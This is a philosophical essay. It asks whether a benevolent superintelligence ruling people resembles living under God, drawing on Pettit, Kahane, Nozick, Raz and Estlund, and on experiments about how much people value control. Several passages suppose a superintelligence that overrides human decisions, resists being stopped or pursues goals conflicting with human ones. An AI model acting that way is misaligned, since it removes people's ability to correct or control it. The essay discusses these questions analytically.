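Luck takes a more ordinary case from Anca Gheaus, a philosopher who has written on republicanism and the family. Gheaus argues that we could protect children completely from their parents' unchecked power only by giving up things that matter more to them, such as adequate care and intimacy with their parents. Gheaus concludes that parents should dominate their children, but as little as is practicable. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, not to suggest that adults are like children next to God or an AI.

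Gheaus accepts domination in the case of children because they need a kind of care that nobody could give them without it, and children grow up. To extend this example to a superintelligence, one would have to name something equally important that adults could get only from a being they could not control. Preventing the destruction of the galaxy would qualify, but making people healthier and better organised might not.

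"Optimal freedom" is also a slightly misleading name for what this dominator provides. Luck cites Pettit's remark that non-domination comes in degrees, and says that the right dominator would give us as much freedom as possible. But a superintelligence can increase only our freedom from interference by holding back. To give us more of the freedom Sparrow is worried about, it would have to hand over some control of its power, and the more control it gave up, the less it would be a dominator.

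Luck's proposal depends on the superintelligence being the right kind of agent, and he says he is not particularly confident it would be. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, call his approach highly problematic if we grasp how a superintelligence works, and even more problematic if we do not. If we did not understand it, we would be trusting it to limit our freedom for good reasons without being able to tell what its reasons were. Understanding it would help us decide whether to build it, but once it was running, we might understand why it was about to overrule us and still be unable to stop it.

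Luck's last example is another civilisation of aliens, far more advanced than ours, who could interfere with us whenever they liked but are so wise and benevolent that they would do so only when it was right. He finds it suspect, and very self-centred of humans, to wish that no such aliens existed. Most people would probably agree, but they might think differently about inviting the aliens to take over, and building a superintelligence is more like inviting them than like accepting that they exist.

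### Can goodness make a master impossible?

Sparrow's argument may not apply to God, for a reason that Luck passes over quickly. Sparrow said that people would keep their freedom under a powerful being that *could not* act against their interests because it could not want to. Swinburne's God is unable to want to do wrong. Luck uses this to show that God can be an agent despite this limit, but it also suggests that God lacks the power that makes someone a master.

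Philosophers have long disputed whether God can do wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Divine Freedom* reports a widely held view that God's perfect goodness includes moral perfection, which requires moral responsibility. Philosophers generally think that people need free will to be responsible for what they do. If this is also true of God, and if free will requires the ability to do otherwise, then a God who could not do wrong would seem to deserve no credit for doing right. Theists who solve this problem by saying that God could do wrong but never does accept the possibility of wrongdoing that Sparrow's argument requires. Swinburne avoids the problem because he thinks that a being whom nothing could tempt away from the best action is freer than one who might give in to temptation.

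If Swinburne is right, God cannot interfere with people wrongly but can still interfere with them at will. These powers differ because the right action may go against what a person wants, and even against her interests, as Luck's decadent humans discover. The biblical Job complains that there is no umpire who could lay a hand on both him and God. An assurance that God acts only for the best might make Job's losses easier to bear, but it would give him no more say in them.

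Pettit allows that an inner obstacle, such as a phobia, can end domination if it stops the powerful person from doing what they have decided to do. God's goodness is not an obstacle of this kind, because it is part of how God decides. On Pettit's later view, that people are free only if they control the power others have over them, God therefore dominates people however certain it is that God will treat them well. Lovett's view, that reliable and publicly known rules are enough to prevent domination, is more favourable to God, because God's nature binds God more tightly than any constitution binds a government. But the rules also have to be known, and many theists explain suffering by saying that God's reasons are beyond human understanding. A God who had made a covenant in plain terms, and could not break it, would come closer to meeting Lovett's standard.

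A ruler who is good by nature still dominates people, in the sense that he can interfere with them at will, though his goodness removes much of what makes domination frightening. A slave flatters a kind master because the master's mood might change, but nobody has that reason to flatter a perfectly good God, whose mood cannot change and whom flattery could not sway. A believer can reasonably say that people live at God's mercy and have no cause to complain, since the usual complaint about living at someone's mercy is that he might wrong you.

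Not all believers are satisfied with that. A conference paper, *Reformed Theology and the Politics of Divine Authority* (2025), describes Reformed Protestants who are eager to remove domination from their theology, partly because a domineering picture of God can encourage domineering politics. Hewitt (2024), in *Liberating God*, defends classical theism on political grounds. He argues that a form of it that stresses how little we can say about God is a better basis for religiously motivated political commitment than more recent alternatives.

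God is perfectly good by definition, but a superintelligence would not be. Believers would conclude that a cruel being was not God, but a superintelligence could be cruel. People would have to try to make a superintelligence good, and they would need evidence that they had succeeded. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that people would succeed. One challenge they raise to aligning powerful AI with human values is that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones.

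Swinburne's argument that goodness follows from knowledge and freedom does not apply to an AI either. It requires a being influenced only by good reasons, but an AI's aims come from what its designers did, including their mistakes. Bostrom's paperclip machine, for example, might know exactly what would be best for people and still make paperclips.

Engineers might have more success with something like the phobia. An AI might decide to interfere with people but be unable to, because some part of the system outside its control blocked the action. If people set the terms of that block and could change them, the AI would be in Bob's position and would not dominate anyone. On Pettit's account, this would protect our freedom better than perfect goodness does. Sparrow would doubt that any block could hold against a superintelligence, and Luck would point out that it might also stop the AI from saving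 the aliens.

### Pettit's god-like officials

Pettit himself suggested that such beings might be good for freedom. In his 1997 book, he listed what a state must do to prevent domination without becoming a dominator, then worried that human beings might not manage this. Perhaps, he wrote, only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain such a republic. Luck grants that this may be a figure of speech, but thinks the figure works only if incorruptible and very intelligent beings would be better suited than people to run a free state. He therefore suggests that Pettit's intuition may conflict with Sparrow's.

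The remark is weaker evidence than that, because Pettit was asking who could run a republic with all its checks in place, including elections, courts and citizens who can contest what officials do. An incorruptible official would greatly help such a system, but would not be a reason to abolish elections.

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) summarises Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's case for machine-like government. They argue that algorithms could reduce domination because they have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion in applying the law, and are not swayed by hunger or pride. But if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, they add, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials, so that customers can challenge its decisions and the algorithm does not simply carry out its creators' will. Hamilton thinks that the algorithms behind online advertising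 and social media already fail to meet this kind of condition. One of his examples is a man shopping for an engagement ring who has to use a private browser window because advertisements for rings might otherwise appear on other devices and spoil the surprise.

A program that only applies rules cannot dominate anyone, although its owners can use it to dominate people. A superintelligence with its own aims could dominate people itself. It could still serve a republic as an unusually able official, on the same terms as any other, if citizens could dismiss it. Sparrow argues against building one on the grounds that citizens would not be able to do so.

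## Is running your own life worth something in itself?

If the guardian never made a mistake, and you ended up better off whenever it overruled you, you could no longer object that you know your own business best. If life under such a guardian would still lack something, then deciding for yourself must be worth something apart from the results.

Philosophers of religion have a ready-made version of this case, because God is by definition a guardian who makes no mistakes.

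### Nagel's hope

Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher and atheist, wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God. "I don't want the universe to be like that," he said. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiology of Theism* treats this passage as the origin of the modern debate. Nagel said little about his reasons, but the journalist Christopher Hitchens was more specific. *On Preferring God's Non-Existence* (Kraay and Dragos, 2013) quotes his objection to a "celestial despotism" that would watch us continually, convict us of thought-crime and own us even after death. A perfectly good God would hardly be a despot, though, so much of this objection applies to a worse being than the God most philosophers have in mind.

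In *Should We Want God to Exist?*, Kahane (2011) tried to find a complaint that holds even against a perfectly good God. He used the term anti-theism for the view that we should want God not to exist. The losses he describes follow from what God is, not from anything God does wrong. An all-knowing being must know your thoughts, so nobody has complete privacy or is ever truly alone. If God made us to play a part in a cosmic plan and deserves our worship, we are subordinates, and cannot be fully independent or the moral equals of every other rational being. If God's nature is beyond human comprehension, we can never fully understand the universe.

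Kahane also thinks our dignity may be at stake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with parents who have a child merely so that it will become an accomplished musician or help on the farm. These parents use the child for their own purposes, and many religious traditions hold that God made people for God's purposes. The comparison is weaker if God's purpose was for people to flourish, since parents who have a child for its own sake don't wrong it in this way. But such a child is normally free to work out for itself what flourishing would be.

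One of these losses is privacy. In Davis's (2014) dialogue *On Preferring that God Not Exist (or that God Exist)*, William compares God's knowledge of him to voyeurs peeking in at the windows, and his friend Jill calls the comparison absurd. Penner (2015), in *Personal Anti-Theism and the Meaningful Life Argument*, makes a better case for William's objection. People normally choose whom to tell about themselves and how much to tell, and someone who has lost that choice has lost part of what makes her a separate person. God would also know more about her thoughts than she does, because much of her thinking is unconscious. A superintelligence that understood people better than they understood themselves would have the same advantage to a lesser degree.

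### Worse in what way, and for whom?

A promotion can be worse for you in one respect, because it means a longer journey to work, and still be better for you overall. A new airport can be good for the country and bad for the family at the end of the runway. Anti-theists need both distinctions, since someone who says that God's existence would make things worse could mean any of four things. In 2011, Kahane's verdicts on them were roughly these:

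| | Worse in some respects? | Worse overall? |
|---|---|---|
| For a particular person | Yes: she loses complete privacy and independence | Perhaps, if she has built her life around those goods |
| For the world | Yes: it lacks complete moral equality | Probably not: God would bring a great deal of good |

The claims in the left-hand column are modest enough that a believer could accept them. Luck's argument that people who fear a friendly AI should also want God not to exist depends on a claim in the right-hand column, because a loss in one respect might come with much larger gains.

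All four face a technical worry. If God exists necessarily, as many theists hold, then a world without God is impossible and we may have nothing to compare ours with. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several replies, one of which uses the example of Bugs Bunny picking up a hole and throwing it at a wall. Nobody could really pick up a hole, but we all know that he can now jump through the wall. People seem able to set aside what they believe to be necessary and still reason sensibly about the rest. They already do this when they argue that a world made by God would contain less suffering than ours.

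### People who need to be independent

Kahane's best argument that God's existence could be worse overall for someone borrows from Bernard Williams, who complained that utilitarianism can require people to give up the things that give their lives meaning. Suppose a woman has built her life around being her own master, then discovers that she has always been a subordinate with a part in someone else's plan. The life she thought she was leading no longer makes sense, which is a greater loss than losing one good among many.

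Penner turned this into an argument with numbered steps, which come to the following:

1. If God's existence would keep a person from goods that she thinks a meaningful life requires, it would keep her from what she thinks is a meaningful life.
2. If so, it is rational for her to prefer that God not exist.
3. God's existence would keep some people from such goods.
4. So it is rational for those people to prefer that God not exist.

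Klaas Kraay put a hard case to Penner about the second step, in which God's existence would make a mother's life meaningless but give her children eternal bliss. It would seem selfish of her to hope that there is no God. Penner replies that if her children's bliss gives her life meaning, then her life is not meaningless. If it doesn't, we may doubt that a perfectly good God would make her life meaningless for the sake of their happiness. That may answer the example, but Kraay is right that something can be worse for me and still be what I should hope for.

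Penner objects that the argument relies on what the woman thinks would make her life meaningful, and people are often wrong about this. They work for years towards something, get it, and find that it has made life less worth living. So the argument shows only that the woman's preference fits with her other beliefs, and she could still have a meaningful life under God without the goods she thought she needed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kirk Lougheed, another philosopher in this debate, replies that Penner would have to deny that independence, privacy and understanding can contribute to a meaningful life, though few people would deny that they can.

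Lougheed's reply is not quite enough, because God's existence would rule out only the complete version of these goods, and it is doubtful that anyone needs that. Nobody has it now, since, as Penner points out, we all begin life dependent on other people and many of us end it that way. Kraay and Dragos add that people can live well while pursuing something impossible. Thomas Hobbes tried hard to prove that π is a fraction, and Kraay and Dragos imagine a contemporary of his, Schmobbes, who did nothing else. They see no reason why his life could not have been rich and meaningful.

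These replies suit a God who mostly leaves people to run their own lives. Under such a God, the woman can still choose her work, change her mind about politics and move to Peru. The replies are much less useful for defending a guardian that chooses her job for her, because she then loses the ordinary independence that adults have and value. Penner counts this independence as a good, and thinks something has gone wrong when illness or unjust imprisonment takes it away.

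### Could a good God make things worse overall?

Kraay and Dragos argue that God's existence could not make the world far worse overall, whatever privacy or independence is worth. Most philosophers accept that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would permit an evil only if doing so were necessary to secure a sufficiently great good or prevent a sufficiently great evil. If losing our privacy is an evil, it must therefore serve such a purpose. They call this a judo move because any harm the anti-theist finds becomes evidence of some compensating good. Several philosophers concluded that overall anti-theism was incoherent.

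The first of two answers Kahane gives in *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?* is that having less good is not the same as suffering an evil. Our lives would perhaps be better if we could fly like angels, but our inability to fly is not an evil. A world with God could likewise contain less good than a world without God.

His second answer is more interesting and does not depend on how we use the word "evil". God cannot stop being all-knowing, so the only way for God to prevent the loss of our privacy would be not to create us. A good God would therefore compare a world that contains God and people with one that contains God and no people. The anti-theist compares a world that contains God and people with one that contains people and no God. Kahane illustrates this with some invented amounts of value:

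| | People exist | No people exist |
|---|---|---|
| God exists | 10 | 5 |
| God does not exist | 14 | 1 |

God does right to create people, since a world with God and people has a value of 10 and a world with God alone has a value of 5. A world with people and no God would be better still, at 14, but God could not bring that about. So God can be perfectly good, and permit no pointless evil, in a world that would have been better without God.

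Kraay and Dragos make a similar argument about individuals. Many philosophers hold that God would let a person suffer only if she herself benefits in the end, so it seems God's existence could not make her worse off overall. Kahane replies that God's choice was whether to create her at all. Parents know that any child they have will go through some hardship, and they may still have one if they expect its life to be good. They don't owe the child compensation just because we can imagine it being born into another family without those hardships.

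I find no gap in this reply, but it shows only that anti-theism is coherent. Someone still has to argue for the 14.

Unlike God, a superintelligence could switch itself off. A perfectly good one would do so if people would be better off without it. If it stayed, it must have judged that people were better off with it, even allowing for their lost independence. The judo move therefore works better for a perfect machine than for God. But it depends on the machine giving independence its proper weight, and that weight is what is in dispute. People thinking of building the machine would therefore have to settle that weight for themselves.

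### What believers say we would gain

Kahane accepts that God would bring enormous benefits, and some atheists feel their absence keenly. Bertrand Russell wrote to a lover in 1911 that he was "hungry for your God and blaspheming him". *If There is a Hole it is Not God-Shaped* (Kahane 2018), which quotes the letter, argues that God's existence would still not make for the best possible universe, because a universe without God could contain much of what Russell longed for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, for example, that a being slightly less powerful and knowledgeable than God could provide an afterlife and see that justice was done. But people would then be living under another guardian, with most of the same losses.

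Kahane gives several replies to the objection that eternal bliss from God would far outweigh the loss of some independence. An infinitely long life of mild pleasure might be worse than a short, rich one, so an endless good does not always outweigh a finite one. Torture is worse than subordination, but on the usual religious view people can suffer torture only during their time on earth, whereas they would be God's subordinates forever. He also suggests that independence might have such priority that no amount of other goods could make up for losing it. This last suggestion is hard to believe, since few parents would refuse a cure for their child because the doctor who offered it would always be their superior.

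Miksa (2026) takes the opposite approach in *Becoming Perfect and Other Axiological Advantages of Theism*, arguing that God's existence leaves us with nearly all the goods that anti-theists want. He says that privacy matters only because other people might misuse what they learn. A loving husband with nothing to hide does not mind if his wife finds out about the present he has bought her, and God would never use a secret against anyone. Complete justice also requires a judge who knows what people intended, so it would rule out complete privacy even if some lesser power did the judging.

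The point about justice is good, but the point about the husband leaves out the choice that Penner described. A man may have nothing to hide from his wife and still want to be the one who tells her about his first marriage. If she has already read about it in his diary, he can't be, however kindly she took it. Penner still ends up closer to Miksa than to Kahane. He thinks that privacy matters much less when the one who knows everything is perfectly good, and that it would be a greater good for God to know the worst about us and love us anyway. Being known and loved in this way is central for many believers. They want God to know them, so it would be a mistake to call it compensation for lost privacy.

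Miksa disagrees most sharply with Kahane about independence. Kahane wrote that in a universe with God "we remain in a child-like state", never fully in charge of our lives. Miksa replies that God lets people decide what matters most, their own eternal fate. Miksa allows for a God who lets each person choose between heaven, an existence apart from God, and ceasing to exist. An atheist could then have exactly the life and death she expected, and everyone else would have more options than in a world without God.

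More options do not necessarily make someone her own master. The slave in Boccacci's example had more to choose from when her master added oranges and strawberries to the fruit, but he still decided what she could choose. If God sets the options, God's generosity does not answer Kahane's complaint about who is in charge.

Miksa's better answer is that God raises the saved up. Catholics believe in the beatific vision, a direct sight of God that unites people with him so closely that they share in the divine nature. Miksa argues that only a perfect being could offer this, and that it would remove most of the pain of being God's inferior. If he is right, people under God are more like heirs than pets. A superintelligence might conceivably offer something similar by raising people to its own level, and one that meant to do so would be much easier to accept than one that meant to look after us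 forever.

Kraay and Dragos's examples of acceptable subordination are children under their parents and citizens under the law. But children grow up and citizens have some say in their laws, so both examples support Miksa's heirs better than they support a permanent guardian.

### Can you love a God you would be better off without?

Ballard (2024), in *The Threat of Anti-Theism*, argues that most practising believers could not also be anti-theists, who think God's existence is bad for us overall, even though whether God exists and whether that is good for us are separate questions. The God of the Bible is supposed to deserve complete and joyful devotion from everyone. If God's existence were bad for us overall, Ballard says, this devotion would be irrational, and the religion that calls for it would be mistaken. Anti-theism therefore threatens belief in the God of the Bible, and believers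 need an answer to it.

In *Anti-Theists cannot have Theistic Faith*, Jackson (2025) reaches a related conclusion by arguing that faith in God's existence requires an overall positive attitude to it. You can believe that you have missed your flight without liking it, but if you have faith that your friend will win her match, you want her to win. On this view, people who want God not to exist, think they are right to want this, and believe that God makes things worse overall cannot normally have such faith, although they could still act as if they had it.

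Jackson leaves room for milder regrets. Someone may think that God's existence costs her some independence, and even wish at times that it were otherwise, as long as she is glad on balance that there is a God. Jackson quotes Ballard's comparison with marriage, in which you cannot stay devoted to someone you think makes your life worse overall. Most married people could name something they gave up without being disloyal. So believers can grant that Kahane has found real losses, but they cannot easily agree with him that God's existence makes life worse overall.

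### Nozick's machines

Some philosophers have tried to isolate the value of living your own life without bringing God into it. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes an imaginary experience machine that could give you any experiences you chose in advance. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, but it would seem to you that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and you would not know that you were in the tank. Nozick thought that we would have good reason not to plug in, because we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them. He said that we also want to be a certain sort of person, and that someone floating in a tank is not brave, kind or witty.

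A perfect guardian differs from the experience machine in one important way, because what it gives you is real. If it finds you a friend, you have a friend. Nozick's less famous result machine is more like the guardian. It produces in the real world whatever result you would have produced yourself, so its users aren't deceived about anything. Nozick still found it disturbing, and said that what disturbed him most about such machines was "their living of our lives for us". If he is right, the experience machine lacks more than contact with reality, and a guardian that does everything for you could give you a real life that is still not much of your own achievement.

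Morgan Luck uses a similar thought about God in *Does a world created by God have more bestowed worth?* (2026). The paper replies to Ballard, who claimed that a world gains extra worth from being made by God, as a sketch on your wall would if it turned out to be by Leonardo da Vinci. Luck imagines that Aladdin asks a genie to make him as good an artist as Leonardo and then paints a portrait as good as the *Mona Lisa*. Luck thinks the painting may be brilliant but gains no extra worth from its maker, because Aladdin's skill took him no effort to acquire. God's goodness took God no effort either, so on this view a world gains no such worth from being made by God. Luck draws on Gwen Bradford, who argues that achievements are valuable because they are difficult. On her view, a perfect guardian that removed every difficulty would leave people with the results but no achievements.

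A guardian that recognized the value of struggle would leave people some difficulties to overcome, as a good teacher does. Whether their achievements would then be their own depends partly on how much of the struggle the guardian had arranged.

Psychologists and philosophers have since asked people whether they would plug into the tank. Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse partly because they prefer whatever life they are used to. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he reversed the question, asking students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. 87% chose to stay when told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and half chose to stay even when told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

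Dan Weijers took this further in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014). When participants read a version of Nozick's original story, 84% said it would be best not to connect to the machine. Weijers also described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half far more. In this case, 55% said it would be best for the stranger to connect. Much of the resistance to the machine therefore seems to come from attachment to one's present life rather than a settled belief that only real lives are good.

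Neither experiment cleanly tests the value of running your own life. A prisoner has little control over his real life, so he gives up little by staying in the tank. People who turn down Monaco may be thinking of the family they believe they have. Nozick's tank takes away both reality and action, so we can't tell from a refusal which loss people minded. A survey about the result machine would be a more direct test.

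### What people will pay for control

Economists have studied this question by offering people money to give up control. People usually have ordinary reasons to keep it, such as distrust of the person who would take over, so the experimenter has to separate these reasons from any value that control has in itself.

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), by Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz, measures how much people value making a decision themselves, apart from its outcome. In the first part of the experiment, each participant could make a decision about a risky project herself or hand it to another participant. She stated the minimum effort the other would have to put in before she would hand it over. At that level of effort, she was indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up. Each option amounted to a lottery, with a given chance of each payment. In the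 second part, the experimenters offered her the same lotteries with no decision attached and asked how much money each was worth to her.

If she cared only about payments, she should have valued the two lotteries equally. Suppose instead that she valued the lottery from handing over at 70 and the one from keeping control at 60. She had treated them as equal when the second came with control, so control must have been worth the other 10 to her. That is 16.7% of 60, which is also the average gap that Bartling and his colleagues found. A large majority of their participants put some value on making the decision itself.

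In *The Control Premium* (2014), David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler asked participants how likely they thought they and a partner were each to answer a quiz question correctly. Participants then chose whether to bet on themselves or on their partner. To maximize their expected earnings given those estimates, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to stay in control. For example, someone who rates her own chance at 60% and her partner's at 65% gives up 5/65 of her expected winnings, or just under 8%, if she bets on herself.

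Owens and his colleagues measured beliefs separately, so simple overconfidence does not explain their result. Pride might explain it, because winning by your own answer is more satisfying than winning by somebody else's, which is close to what Bradford says about achievement. The participants in both experiments were also choosing between themselves and another person. They may have disliked depending on someone else more than they liked deciding, which would support Pettit's account of freedom more than the value of autonomy.

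People seem to care about having control over machines too, but they may be satisfied with very little of it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts and let them choose whether to rely on an imperfect statistical model that outperformed them. People were much more willing to use the model if they could adjust its answers, but how far they could adjust them made little difference. This makes it harder to infer the value of self-government from people's choices, since a guardian could satisfy the same wish by letting us make small changes that hardly affected the outcome.

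The wish for human control also varies with what people have been thinking about. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (2023), Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright report eight experiments with 2,462 participants. People prompted to think about God became more willing to consider an AI's recommendations, and relied less on human ones, in choices ranging from food to mutual funds and dental treatment. The results best fit the explanation that thoughts of God made people feel small and reminded them that humans make mistakes. Data on the use of automated financial advisers by 53,563 people in 21 countries were consistent with this shift towards AI. But people can reject a recommendation, so the experiments don't show that they would let an AI decide for them.

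### Wanting control and its being worth having

Even if all these results are sound, and people everywhere will pay something to decide for themselves, it doesn't follow that deciding is valuable in itself. People pay for many things that do them no good, and Penner's point about meaningful lives, that we can be wrong about what is worth having, applies here too. A liking for control could also be a habit that outlasts its usefulness. For most of history, people who left their affairs to others did badly, so we may still want control under a perfect guardian, just as we still feel afraid behind the glass at the top of a tall building.

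Likewise, if everyone gladly let the guardian run their lives, that would not prove that they had lost nothing. People can adapt to a loss until they no longer mind it, as a slave who learns to please his master may stop wanting to be free.

People's desire to run their own lives gives a good guardian some reason to hold back, because being overruled hurts and humiliates them. But that reason depends entirely on the desire, and a sufficiently powerful guardian could alter us slightly and painlessly so that we no longer minded. If control mattered only because we want it, this would be as good a solution as letting us decide, and probably an easier one. Most people will feel that it would be much worse. That reaction isn't proof, but it is hard to explain unless running your own life is worth something whether or not you want it.

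## Does greater wisdom give a right to rule?

Most of us defer to people who know better than we do, and we are often right to. Plato based a system of government on this idea. In the *Republic*, he compares a city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has studied navigation. They dismiss the one man who has studied it as a useless stargazer. Plato wants philosophers to rule because he thinks they know what is good, while everyone else has only opinions about it. The city selects them young and trains them until they are fifty. They own almost nothing and would rather be doing philosophy, so they have little reason to abuse their power.

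Political philosophers call rule by those who know best "epistocracy". *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out an influential argument for it: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know the answers should rule. Many democrats reply that politics is a matter of personal preference, or that knowledge of the answers is evenly spread. The second reply doesn't work against God or a superintelligence, and few people believe that every political question is a matter of preference. The argument therefore depends on its last step, that those who know the answers should rule.

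### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His "service conception" treats authority as a service to the people who obey. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, quotes its main principle, the normal justification thesis. Under this thesis, someone normally has authority over you if you would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to you by accepting their directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons yourself. These must be reasons you already have, so a brilliant being would not gain authority over you by giving orders that helped you serve its own purposes.

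Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, imagines that your neighbour on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor on board cannot treat him but can tell you how to. You have a duty to try to save him, and the best way to do that is to follow the doctor's instructions because the doctor gives them.

Raz also holds that a directive replaces your own reasons rather than adding to them. Placani illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. The board should already have considered the fun, the noise and the risk of accidents, so a member who weighs the fun against the ban counts the fun twice. The ban gives her a reason to keep her slide at home and a second reason not to act on the considerations the board has dealt with. Raz calls the second an exclusionary reason, and says it wins "not by weight but by kind". It applies only within the board's jurisdiction,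 which does not cover what she wears on deck.

Another condition, the independence condition, requires that in the matter at hand it be better to act on the right reasons than to decide for yourself. Viehoff mentions romantic choices as a case where this may not hold. Even if your mother could pick a better husband for you than you could, it might be more important for you to choose him yourself.

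An authority's scope can also differ from person to person. In one of Raz's examples, an expert pharmacologist may not be bound by the government's judgement about which drugs are safe, although the rest of us are. Far fewer people could claim an exemption from a superintelligence's authority, because it would know more than the pharmacologist too.

### Seventy against ninety-five

Suppose that you choose rightly 70 times in 100, and the guardian 95 times. If each choice is between two options and your mistakes are unrelated to the guardian's, you will disagree about 32 choices in 100. The guardian will be right in 28.5 of these, or 89%. If you obey only when you agree, you will still choose rightly only 70 times in 100. Overruling the guardian helps only if you can pick out disagreements in which you are more likely to be right than it is. If the aim is to choose rightly as often as possible,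 this is a good reason to let the guardian's directives replace your judgement.

The independence condition adds another aim. Suppose a right choice is worth 1, and each choice you make for yourself is worth an extra *v*, whether or not you get it right. On average, a choice you make yourself is worth 0.70 + *v*, and a choice you leave to the guardian is worth 0.95, so deferring is better only if *v* is below 0.25.

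A guardian that never made a mistake would raise that limit only to 0.30, so perfection adds little to a very good guardian's claim. Your own competence matters more. If you were right only 40 times in 100, the limit for the original guardian would be 0.55.

*v* also depends on the decision. The wrong dose of a dangerous drug could kill you, so choosing the dose yourself is worth almost nothing compared with getting it right. For a choice of career, *v* might well be above 0.30, and then even a perfect guardian should leave the choice to you. The experiments on control suggest that *v* is fairly low, at least for small sums of money. Bartling, Fehr and Herz's 16.7% premium would raise the worth of your own choices from 0.70 to about 0.82, which is still below the worth of the guardian's choices.

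But the guardian could also just give advice. Suppose that hearing its advice before you decide raises your score to 90. The totals for 100 choices are then:

| | *v* = 0 | *v* = 0.1 | *v* = 0.25 | *v* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You decide alone | 70 | 80 | 95 | 110 |
| You obey the guardian | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| You hear its advice, then decide | 90 | 100 | 115 | 130 |

Obedience is now better only if *v* is below 0.05. Much of the case for being ruled by a wise being supports only listening to its advice. Obedience is still clearly better when there is no time for advice, when people are too frightened or tempted to take it, or when everybody has to do the same thing.

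Placani doubts anyone could do this calculation. If the value of choosing rightly and the value of choosing for yourself have no common measure, you cannot know whether the independence condition holds. That may be true of the hardest cases, but you can know that *v* is tiny for the drug without knowing its exact size.

A more serious problem is that the sum treats every choice alike. You lose very little by handing over one choice in a hundred, but handing over all of them leaves you with no life of your own to run, and that loss may be much greater than a hundred small ones. If *v* is 0.1, deferring on all 100 choices appears to gain you 15 (95 against 80), but it would still be a mistake if having no say in anything were a loss of more than 15. You could therefore be right to defer on each choice taken by itself and still regret where you ended up.

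### What makes you boss?

In an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, the philosopher David Estlund called the step from knowing to ruling the "expert/boss fallacy" (*Expert/Boss Fallacy*, Cato Unbound, 2006). Caplan thought that voters were badly ignorant of economics and that politics should rely more on experts. Estlund replied, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, he said, we could find out whether Catholics had a right to rule everyone else just by finding out whether Catholicism was true. And if Catholics were powerful enough, nobody else would have to agree that it was.

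In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund says that there is sometimes a satisfactory answer to the question of what makes someone boss, but that "because I know best" isn't one. He thinks expertise justifies political authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken. It need not be acceptable to the crazy or vicious. He conjectures that no claim of the form "we are the ones who know, and you are not" would meet this standard.

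Estlund grants that the expert is right when he makes the charge of fallacy, so the charge applies to a perfect guardian as much as to an economist. He defends his acceptability test, however, by pointing out that a well-educated elite may have biases nobody has noticed yet. A perfect guardian would have no biases, but reasonable people could still doubt that it was perfect, so it would pass the test only if its perfection were obvious. Even universal agreement would not settle the matter, since a sufficiently clever being could probably persuade people whether or not they had good reason to agree.

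According to Cato Unbound, Caplan answered that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us", and that the acceptability test comes close to a circular defense of democracy. Mulligan argues that objections like Estlund's would also defeat democracy and every other plausible arrangement. Caplan and Mulligan have a point, since reasonable people can object to majority rule too. But a majority does not ask the people it outvotes to believe they are less wise, which makes its decisions easier to accept.

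Raz avoids the fallacy by supplying the missing premise, that the guardian is boss because obeying it helps you do what you already have reason to do. But this falls short of a right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the power to impose duties on people from a claim to their obedience, which means that they owe it to the ruler. If you ignore the doctor on the plane and the patient dies, you have wronged the patient, but it is hard to see how you have wronged the doctor. If you sell shares that a financial adviser told you to keep, you may have been foolish, but you have probably wronged nobody. So a guardian's wisdom can make it your duty to obey when other people's lives or rights depend on it, but in your own affairs it seems to show only that obeying would be wise.

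### Recognising the wise

Viehoff accepts that some people know better than others what politics should achieve, and he does not rely on Estlund's acceptability test. He argues that an expert's authority is meant to make up for your own unreliability. It can do so only if you are better at identifying the expert and what she requires of you than at judging the original question.

The 70/95 example shows how reliably you would have to identify the real guardian. If false guardians always lead you wrong and you pick the real one with probability *q*, obeying your pick makes you right with probability 0.95 × *q*. That beats your own 0.70 only if *q* is above about 74%. If false guardians were right half the time, *q* would only need to be above about 44%. If the real guardian were perfect, the 74% threshold would fall only to 70%. The difficulty comes mainly from your fallibility, not the guardian's,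 so this argument is almost as strong against a perfect being.

We can often recognise experts in other fields. Someone who can't make shoes can still judge a shoemaker by whether the shoes fit. Viehoff thinks moral expertise is different, because we can only assess someone's moral record by using our own moral judgement, which that person's authority was supposed to correct. People who disagree about morality will also pick different experts. It isn't enough for each person to have good reason to obey some expert, because a political ruler needs authority over most of the population.

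One way round this is for people to follow a rule without knowing its purpose. Children can benefit from their parents' better judgement by obeying them, even if they don't know that this judgement is why they should obey. Citizens might likewise follow a rule such as "obey the council of elders", which works as long as the elders are wise. Viehoff expects such a rule to decay, because people who want power will find ways to become elders without becoming wise, and citizens who don't know what the rule is for won't notice that it has stopped working.

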